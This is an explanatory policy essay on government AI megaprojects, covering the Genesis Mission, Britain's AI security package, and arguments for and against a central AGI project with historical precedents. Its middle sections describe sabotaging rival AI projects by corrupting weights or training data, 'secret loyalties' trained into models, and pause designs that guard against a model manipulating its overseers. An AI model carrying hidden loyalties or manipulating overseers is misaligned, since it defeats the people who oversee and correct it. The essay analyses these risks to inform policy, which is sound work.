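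For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office of AI and quantum computing, which would support the mission. But total funding for the department's science programmes would rise by only $116 million, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. If that total includes the new office, most of the office's budget would have to come from other research. The same request would end most funding for atmospheric and environmental system science, according to AIP. In a November interview with Zhang (2026), published in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

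Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. FedScoop reported that a draft from Senate appropriators capped Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million, and that in late November the department was still running on a temporary extension of its 2026 funding. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that Gil wants more money and a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent. The programme has a ten-year goal but currently depends on a president who leaves office in January 2029 and on annual congressional budgets.

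### How much of it serves national security

Four of the 18 challenges in the White House announcement are mainly about defence or security. Agencies will use AI to speed up the design of weapon components, qualify materials for the nuclear arsenal, trace nuclear debris to its source and detect biological threats. Work on microchips and quantum sensors would also have military uses. The other challenges include childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the analysis of space data.

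The awards lean further towards civilian science. October's winners include projects on geothermal energy, enzymes, particle physics and rare-earth extraction. Even Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which designs nuclear weapons, listed fusion, biology, Earth science and fundamental physics among the subjects of the ten projects it will lead. Some classified work may not appear in public lists, and the Pentagon's $1.3 billion would shift the balance considerably towards defence if Congress provided it.

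Most of the portfolio counts as security work under a broader definition of security. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, justifies the programme partly by China's progress in scientific publishing, research facilities, batteries and nuclear energy. But almost any research would qualify on that basis, so the definition is little help in deciding what to fund. Genesis is better described as a science programme with a defence component than as a national security moonshot.

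### What Genesis had delivered by the end of 2026

The 270-day deadline for demonstrating the platform fell on 21 August 2026. FedScoop lists the platform's unveiling among the first year's achievements. The Department of Energy had also released open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), published software tools for researchers and started a fellowship. Laboratory teams had prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI, but Gil told FedScoop that a "huge amount of effort" remained and that upgrades to scientific instruments were unfinished.

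These are mostly tools and preparation. The nine-month projects selected in July cannot finish before about April 2027, so a shortage of discoveries in December 2026 is weak evidence about whether the programme works. The Phase I awards are a sensible way to begin because an idea that fails costs less than $1 million.

The whole programme will be harder to judge, because America spends about $1 trillion a year on research and no agreed measure would show that this money had become twice as productive. IFP complains that the department chose 26 challenges, largely drawn from existing laboratory projects, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal. It recommends a handful of priorities with numerical targets, in areas where government has an advantage, such as basic science, classified research and the electricity grid. The $60 million nuclear project already has such targets. It aims to halve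 both reactor development time and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

Having so many goals makes Genesis hard to evaluate, but there is a political reason for it. IFP expects members of Congress to resist a shorter list if it leaves out the laboratory in their state. The current projects reach all 50 states, which may be what keeps the programme funded.

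### Britain's selective version

Britain has less money than the United States and no public plan to match the largest AI laboratories. An older Council on Geostrategy paper, *AI power and British strategy*, concluded that AI was too expensive for national governments to develop alone. It called the £500 million then available over two years "grossly insufficient" without private investment.

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, set out the current strategy in a speech in April 2026. She said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Britain should respond by concentrating on a few things it does better than anyone else. DSIT's account of the speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, describes the aim as becoming a "keystone" that other countries cannot cut out. Britain would keep buying the best foreign technology, but back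 more British firms, develop a plan for AI chips and work with other middle-sized powers.

The October 2026 package follows this approach. The items with a total in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) come to about £620 million, and two-thirds of that falls under AI security:

| Purpose | Public money |
| --- | --- |
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million |
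| AI Security Institute, which tests new models | £120 million |
| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Investment in British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million |
| Public contracts for AI research and development | £60 million |
| Local partnerships, economic research, chip-design training and a prize | £86 million |

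The package includes no funding for a general frontier model, and security makes up a larger share of it than of the published Genesis projects. The whole package costs less than a large American data centre.

A country that spends everything on one enormous AI model might be badly placed if a different method overtakes it, which is a technical reason to keep several options open. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) describes an April 2026 report from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre that identifies 15 emerging approaches to AI, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. The centre expects progress to come from combining them. It recommends a permanent group to assess new AI methods for national security, a wider range of skills, secure places to test advanced systems, and faster adoption.

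The government has made at least one investment of this kind. In April its Sovereign AI unit backed Ineffable Intelligence, a British company working on AI that teaches itself, DSIT reported. But the Turing Institute report also predicts that large-scale computing will remain a major advantage and that automated AI research will multiply the number of ideas people can pursue at once. The biggest laboratories have the most computing power and the best models for automating research, so they may explore the 15 approaches before Britain does.

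### Dependence on the firms

A mission programme leaves the government relying on companies for the AI models its projects use. Genesis researchers use models and software from industry partners, which have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access, tokens and other help, according to FedScoop. That is more than three times the value of the awards the Energy Department announced in the first year. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its public funding. In the Treasury's announcement of the deal, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not afford to rely entirely on technology from overseas.

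Credits run out, and a firm can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse certain uses. Refusals are a particular risk for a biosecurity laboratory, because its legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens may look like the ones a company's safeguards should block. If a supplier replaced its model halfway through a three-year project, researchers would have to check whether their earlier results still held.

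Supporters of missions reply that companies also depend on the government, because they want its data, instruments and scientists. IFP thinks well-designed partnerships would let public researchers learn from industry instead of simply handing it money and expertise. Similarly, Kendall's keystone argument is that a country with something indispensable to offer can bargain for access.

Companies have more bargaining power than the government, however, because they can cut off access to their models at short notice, while the government cannot remove what a company's model has already learned from its data. The executive order requires data-use agreements and strict access controls, and IFP suggests systems that show each partner only the data it needs. Britain would struggle to offer something that foreign suppliers can't do without. The package's £18 million for chip-design training is unlikely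 to deter any of them from withdrawing access.

The government can also build some models itself. IFP notes that general models will not be enough for many Genesis challenges, which need specialised ones. Gil counts frontier models tailored to science among his measures of success, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). A specialised open-weight model would keep working if a supplier withdrew. But IFP puts industry's recent investment in AI data centres at over $100 billion, and it advises the department to consider coordinating and reducing risk instead of trying to lead alone.

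That may be enough for research on reactors or enzymes, since a team that lost one supplier could switch to another or accept slower progress with an older model. But it does not address the security case for a central project, because the weights of the most capable models would remain in private laboratories, as exposed to theft as before.

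## The case against a central government project

A central project would keep the most valuable model weights in one guarded facility, which a mission programme cannot do. Opponents of a central project think it would create worse problems than it would solve. Some of them want private firms to carry on developing AI, while others want everyone to stop.

### Rivals might sabotage it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that China would not sit and wait while the United States ran a Manhattan Project for AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang later went to Meta to lead its AI work. (Schmidt also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose memo called for several AGI moonshots.) Their reasoning has five steps:

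1. If one state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state may be able to dominate all the others. It might, for example, locate their nuclear submarines and so weaken their ability to retaliate.
2. If the state loses control of the system, every other country is in danger too.
3. Rivals therefore want to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.
4. They can probably do so, because a large AI project is easy to find and hard to protect.
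5. A government that knows this expects to lose its investment, so it holds back.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

The case against a central project depends heavily on how easily a rival could disable it. The rival's spies would first find out what the project was doing, and at most companies an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the weights or training data so that the finished model performed worse than expected. Training results are hard to predict, so managers might blame bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, then fire missiles at the data centre. It could also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

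Burying the data centre would not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Adding chips later would be extremely difficult, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical American project in a desert compound, visible to satellites and aiming for a "strategic monopoly". The US-China Commission's short recommendation mentions neither a compound nor a monopoly, so the paper's criticism is aimed at a more aggressive plan than the one the Commission published. Still, the Commission did propose a race, and Beijing might not distinguish between the two plans.

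Deterrence also needs maintenance. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to spell out which acts would lead to which responses, keep AI chips away from terrorists and build data centres far from cities. They also want both sides to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help prevent attacks on facilities that only run consumer services.

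This last idea conflicts with the security case for a central project. Harris and Harris want a fully secure site as protection against China, but if the deterrence argument is right, building one would itself be a provocation.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence and international cooperation as promising, but argues that threats of sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than halt it permanently, and could lead to war. It also argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

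It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look just like one that is about to produce a slightly better chatbot. A rival would have to judge the difference from stolen messages and satellite pictures, then decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean solution. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it can't deter the project's managers if they never discover it.

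Some evidence comes from September 2026, when OpenAI claimed that it had probably reached the onset of AGI. No state is known to have disabled its data centres in response. Other governments may not have believed the claim, or may have thought the model was not dangerous enough to act against. If Harris and Harris are right about espionage, China may have preferred to copy the work.

The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on who owns the laboratory. A private company close to superintelligence should alarm Beijing about as much as a US government laboratory would. Supporters of a central project can therefore reply that if sabotage is coming anyway, the work should be done where the government can guard it. The deterrence argument is a good reason not to announce a bid for dominance, but a weaker reason to oppose public ownership.

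### One project would concentrate power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) focuses more on how the project would affect its own country. Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, considers what would happen if all Western AGI work merged into one project.

The merged project would have more resources than any single laboratory has today, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitor to keep up with, it could hold back its best systems instead of selling them, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. The project and the White House would also become less independent of each other, because a president can pay close attention to one AGI project more easily than to five.

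At the extreme, Forethought's researchers worry about a coup. Someone inside the project might train "secret loyalties" into a model, so that it appeared to serve the public but actually served one person or faction. When several companies have comparable systems, a rival's experts might detect such loyalties, and no single group has all the most capable AI, but a lone project removes both protections.

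The essay concedes that a central project would have several advantages. It would reduce the incentive for Western laboratories to neglect safety in order to beat each other. It would also have fewer systems to defend, and help from the government's best security people. If pooling chips gave the United States a bigger lead over China, the project would have time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. This is Aschenbrenner's argument for using some of the lead to work on safety.

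There is reason to doubt each of these benefits. Teams inside one project can race each other, and competing companies sometimes try to outdo each other on safety. Weights are harder to steal from a single store, but spies would put more effort into stealing them and might start earlier. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, which could leave the American lead unchanged or smaller. A president who had presented the project to voters as a race would find it awkward to announce a pause.

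Forethought's essay concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but that the balance is very uncertain. The researchers put the risk from misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from their developers' intentions) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it much higher could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project, since each additional laboratory adds to the chance that someone builds an uncontrollable system.

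They also assumed that the government could regulate several companies well enough to limit racing between them. That assumption looks weaker after 2026, when the main agreement with the companies was the voluntary White House accord. But if the government is too weak to regulate five laboratories, it may not be much better at running a laboratory itself.

Good design might limit the danger. The project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also restrict the project's right to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. Aschenbrenner trusts the existing checks on government. Forethought replies that the project's managers might ignore such limits once they had enough power. The best argument for keeping more than one laboratory is that competition is harder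 to undo than a policy.

The essay argues that high training costs lead to few AGI projects but not necessarily to one, though some people think rising costs make a single project inevitable. If developing AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market would each earn $125 billion, enough to cover their costs.

A different remedy is to share control among countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an AGI project run jointly by several governments, though its researchers present most of it as unfinished work they don't plan to continue. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project.

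### Officials might choose badly

Adam Thierer made the free-market case in June 2026 in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. His argument covers government stakes in AI companies as well as a Manhattan Project for AI. Bernie Sanders had argued that the government should own half of the big AI companies, and Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and such stakes "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both.

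His main argument is that markets discover which ideas and business models work. Most people can't tell in advance, but companies try different ones and competition sorts them out. If the government owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support, which technical methods to develop and which uses mattered. He expects this to cause stagnation and endanger speech and freedom.

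An administration that owned the leading model could use it for political advantage, for example by influencing the model's answers about an election or giving friendly companies access first. A private owner could do the same, but its customers could switch to a competitor.

Thierer's argument from discovery is weaker where a failed experiment hurts people outside the market. When a phone app fails, its investors lose money and other companies learn from the mistake. If a company loses control of a dangerous model, the harm falls on people who never invested in it, and there may be no second attempt. The R Street Institute accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to government ownership, which addresses part of this objection but not the theft of model weights, because a competitive market gives a company little reason to pay for security that mostly protects the nation.

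Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, made a narrower complaint about the Commission's proposal in 2024. He found that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, even though one chapter covers AI competition with China at length. He suspected that some of the report's authors had inserted the recommendation to see how people would react.

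Ball noted that the Commission had not explained who would choose between the laboratories' different technical approaches, whether their many foreign researchers could take part, or whether the public would ever get to use the result. At the time, the government was also investigating or trying to break up some of the companies that such a project might have to bring together.

He also questioned whether the project would need one enormous training site. OpenAI had recently introduced o1, a model that improved its answers by computing for longer when used, an approach that calls for different data centres in different places. A project designed that autumn around a single training cluster would have risked a lot of public money on one method just as companies were turning to another.

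A proposal can be sound even if it does not give its reasons. Together, Aschenbrenner and the Special Competitive Studies Project supply much of the missing argument, and a detailed bill could answer most of Ball's questions.

### Banning superintelligence instead

Sanders had moved on from public ownership by September 2026. He and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban anyone from building the superintelligence that a central project would race towards.

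Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the act would ban AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and AI that could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power. The wording changed before the bill reached Congress. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released earlier that month, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" people. The word "match" would have outlawed AGI on most definitions. The later version leaves AI that only equals people to the bill's other rules.

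Under those rules, work on "advanced" AI would stop at once and resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that "advanced" means any system whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations, a figure the department could adjust each year. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded that threshold. During the pause, companies could not train or fine-tune such systems, or release new ones.

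Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The ban could cover existing systems. In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors claim that AI models can already create never-before-seen viruses and automate research into smarter AI.

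The press release says "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence and mentions no exception for a government laboratory. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system's owner to disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative.

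Sanders introduced the Senate bill (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill (H.R. 10538) a day later. Both went to committee, and Tom's Guide reported in November that the proposal was still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though employees at several leading AI companies had endorsed it.

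The midterm elections improved those odds a little. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants her party to make the ban a priority from its first day in control. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, more than the Democrats have, and Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could veto any bill that passed.

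The most serious objection is that an American law doesn't bind China. In 2025, before the bill existed, Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point about voluntary pauses. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without a way to check compliance each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In response, the sponsors would make a worldwide ban the aim of American diplomacy, backed by export controls. Casar also argues that companies shouldn't set their own limits, which he told reporters "is not how this works in any other industry".

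It is also hard to agree on whether an AI has reached human level, as OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI has already shown, and under this bill that judgement could determine whether someone goes to prison. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares many of the sponsors' fears, praised them for acting but called for "a more measured approach".

### Safeguards for a central project

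Most of these objections assume that the project could not halt its own work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes design features that would let it do so. The paper considers what would make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

She considers a far-reaching version, in which the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although people dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Private laboratories would still be privately owned but could no longer do the work they exist to do, which is close to what Thierer fears.

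She gives the project three priorities. Its leaders should keep measuring how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people. They should stay willing to abandon a fast route to AGI if the evidence shows it isn't safe. They should also plan from the start for what happens after success, including how to use a decisive advantage without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible, in which case diplomacy should come first.

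Seven features would put these priorities into practice:

| Feature | What it would involve |
| --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports to the project's leaders, a channel for dissent and protection for whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Agreed danger thresholds, emergency stops and formal checkpoints |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse key decisions |
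| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialised internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Staff who track rivals and prepare for theft, military threats or an internal power grab |
| Verification project | Technology for checking whether countries obey a future agreement, possibly built into chips |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI systems may do in AI research, with closer oversight as the work speeds up |

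Several features come from older institutions. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The dissent channel would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where a panel reviews an employee's technical objection and a representative can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous.

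The pause rules are more unusual. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A designated colleague who had no contact with the model would carry out the order, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Continuing the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. This requirement would limit the damage a foreign agent on the staff could do by raising false alarms.

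The team would also have to stop at fixed points, such as before training the model and before anyone uses it inside the project. At each point it would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Reactor designers must similarly show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

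Nobody can yet produce an equally solid case for very advanced AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. She sees one clear advantage in central control, because a single project can keep to its thresholds without losing ground to a less careful American competitor. But the project would still have foreign competitors, and a Congress that had paid for a race might not tolerate repeated pauses.

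Her plan addresses the concern about recklessness better than the concern about concentrated power. A board with authority from Congress is harder to dismiss than one created by presidential order. But the board would rely mainly on the project's own staff to learn what the models could do, and no rival laboratory would be able to contradict the staff.

### Preparing without a central project

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that wants fewer and clearer goals for the Genesis Mission, has also proposed a programme that doesn't depend on the government building frontier AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) deals with the possibility that AI systems will soon do most AI research themselves. It responds to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development.

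They are unsure how dangerous automated research will be and whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, so they look for measures that would be worth taking even if the danger never arrives. Such a measure should require little money or effort, or be useful anyway. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should not put more cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

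The 23 measures fall into seven areas: transparency, the government's own expertise, risk management, verification technology, society's ability to withstand disruption, competition with China, and diplomacy. On transparency, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, but they don't want a law requiring companies to publish all of it. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks and to report incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, contains a version of this and would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one involving a model they use only internally.

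If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would use incentives rather than take over the laboratories. The incentives would encourage companies to move people and computing power away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer, or towards spreading the benefits of existing AI.

The programme avoids most of the objections to a central project because it creates no single target for sabotage and no state monopoly. Much of it would be useful whether Congress later chose a ban, a national laboratory or neither. Fist and colleagues warn that their version of pacing will be impossible without preparation now, because most of the relevant information is inside the companies. Aschenbrenner would probably say that even good preparation is too slow. Whether he is right depends on how much warning the government gets, so the reporting rules are a good place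 to start.

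## Large programmes that reached their goal

Proposals for a government AI programme often borrow the name of a successful earlier one, such as the Manhattan Project, Apollo or Operation Warp Speed. The Human Genome Project comes up less often, although it is the only one of the four in which a private company tried to beat the government. People cite these programmes because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. But their histories record what they cost and how much went wrong along the way.

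### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb before Germany did and in time to use it in the Second World War. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor produces from uranium. By spring 1942 American scientists had four ways to get these materials. Three would separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, forcing the gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion) or bending a beam of uranium with magnets (the electromagnetic method). The fourth would make plutonium.

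According to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the scientific committee could not tell which of four methods of producing fissile material was most promising, so in May 1942 it recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible. The project cancelled the centrifuge method that November because vibrations kept breaking parts of the trial machine.

The other methods went almost directly from the laboratory to full-scale plants, contrary to normal manufacturing practice. The first electromagnetic units started up in autumn 1943 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with magnets wound partly in silver that the Army had borrowed from the Treasury because copper was scarce. Vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, shut the first unit down in December, and the first four did not run together until April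 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant had a more serious problem. It needed a corrosion-proof barrier with millions of tiny holes per square inch, and nobody could make a good enough one.

The project got help from thermal diffusion, a method of separating uranium by heat that the Navy had been using and the project's leaders had passed over. In 1944 Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a much larger version into operation at Oak Ridge. By then he had stopped looking for a single best method. The thermal and gaseous plants would enrich uranium slightly, and the electromagnetic plant would complete the enrichment. Several disappointing methods worked in combination, whereas people usually defend parallel projects on the ground that one of them may work.

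The bomb's design nearly went wrong too. In the simplest design, a gun fires one piece of nuclear material into another. According to the Department of Energy's online history, this looked so practical that managers gave low priority to the alternative, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material from all sides. Measurements then confirmed that reactor-made plutonium contained too much of an unwanted form, plutonium-240, so the two pieces would melt before they came together. Work on the plutonium gun stopped on 17 July 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, then had to make implosion work, and it successfully tested a plutonium implosion bomb almost exactly a year later. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days of the second.

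The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That is roughly $33 billion at today's prices. The final cost was about 15 times an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Few modern programmes could survive such an overrun, but this one was secret. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

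The Army directed the work, but private companies built and ran most of the plants. Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to produce plutonium, even though its managers saw little chance of mass production by 1945. DuPont was sensitive about accusations of profiteering in the First World War, so it accepted payment of only its costs plus one dollar. It also offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. An AI company would find those terms much harder to accept, because it would give up its main product.

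The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, whose spies never got inside, but it failed against the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence heard about British and American plans for an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). Three of its later sources, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another's spying. Most of the spies were motivated by belief in communism rather than money, and many approached the Soviets themselves. The department's historians doubt that anyone could have kept all the spies out, and they think espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

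This history supports Harris and Harris's concern about theft, but it also suggests that a guarded government site would not be enough to prevent it. Theft could be worse with AI, because someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. After stealing the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, and it did not test a weapon until August 1949.

The Allies hurried to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to Gosling, German scientists were little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies continued to fear one until an intelligence mission in 1944. A government that joins an AI race on uncertain evidence about China could also overestimate its rival's progress and discover the mistake just as late.

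### Apollo

Kennedy chose the Moon partly because America might get there first. In April 1961, the month the Soviet Union put the first human in space, he asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets to a landing. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA had considered such plans as early as 1959 and could answer quickly. The public goal was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them home safely before the decade ended.

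The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, puts Apollo's cost between 1960 and 1973 at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The choice of price index affects the adjusted totals more than disagreement about which activities belonged to Apollo. The Planetary Society uses NASA's own index for aerospace projects, which has risen faster than prices in general. Adjusted for general inflation, $25.8 billion would be closer to $200 billion today.

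Apollo's funding rose tenfold in the programme's first few years and peaked at about $42 billion a year in today's money, as Dreier shows in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026). NASA's own workforce grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. So little was known about the Moon's surface that some scientists feared astronauts would sink into it, and NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to find out more. Dreier argues that the early surge in funding and staff let engineers solve such problems in time. Artemis, the current American Moon programme, has averaged about $6 billion a year since 2017 and plans its first landing for 2028.

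The worst failure came on 27 January 1967, when a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen under pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew could not open it in time. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier capsules without a fatal fire and had underestimated the danger of a test on the ground.

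NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months. It redesigned the hatch to open outwards, replaced much of the flammable material, changed the gas in the cabin at launch, and continued to test rockets without crews. Astronauts flew again in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon nine months later, still within Kennedy's deadline.

A fixed deadline therefore did not prevent a long pause for safety, although the pause came only after three deaths. The programme could stop for that long and still succeed because the cause could be found and fixed, Congress kept paying, and the Soviet Union did not reach the Moon in the meantime. An AI project that stopped for 20 months would probably fall far behind its competitors, and the accident that made it stop might have harmed people far outside the laboratory.

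Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. By 1973, after six landings, NASA's budget proposal stated that the programme had met its objectives and needed no money for the following year. Ending the funding was reasonable for a race to the Moon, but it would be a poor plan for frontier AI. A government that built the best model and then stopped paying would soon own an outdated model whose weights it still had to protect.

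### The claim of 0.4% of national output

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of American output in their years of peak funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chessen and Martell estimate about 0.4% a year for each programme, which is correct only for the peak year.

The averages are about half as large. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports a Planetary Society calculation that the United States would have had to spend $702.3 billion in 2019 to match Apollo's total share of the economy. That is 3.3% of that year's output of about $21.4 trillion, or about 0.23% a year over the programme's 14 fiscal years. The Manhattan Project's average was similar. It cost $2.2 billion, about 0.2% of the roughly $1.05 trillion the economy produced between 1942 and 1946.

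With US economic output now at roughly $30 trillion a year, a programme of the same relative size would cost about $60 billion in an average year and $120 billion at its peak.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the sequence of chemical "letters" in the DNA of humans and several other organisms, such as yeast and the mouse. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health funded the American work, and researchers at 20 universities and research centres in six countries did the sequencing, according to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the American government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

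The Human Genome Project is usually said to have cost $3 billion, which was the original projection for 15 years. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to about $3.7 billion of US funding from 1990 to 2003, or roughly $7 billion at today's prices. Only a small fraction of this went to sequencing the human genome. The rest paid for research on other organisms, disease and ethics, and for new technology and computing methods.

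In 1998 Craig Venter's company Celera announced that it would sequence the human genome with $300 million of private money. DNAdots' educational article *The Human Genome Project* explains that Celera intended to charge for access to the data and patent certain genes. At a meeting in Bermuda two years earlier, the public project's scientists had agreed to release their sequences within 24 hours, so the two sides could not easily work together.

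Celera was much faster than the public project. It started eight years later, but both announced drafts in June 2000. These dates overstate the company's achievement, because Celera could download everything the public scientists had released, while they could not freely use its data.

The public project responded mainly by changing its schedule. In autumn 1998 its leaders moved the finish date from 2005 to 2003 and added an earlier goal of a rough draft, which they soon brought forward to spring 2000. The Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for most of the British work, promised more money. American funding did not rise as sharply, growing by 14% in 1998, 4% in 1999 and 14% in 2000. DNAdots notes that many people credit the competition with making the public project more efficient.

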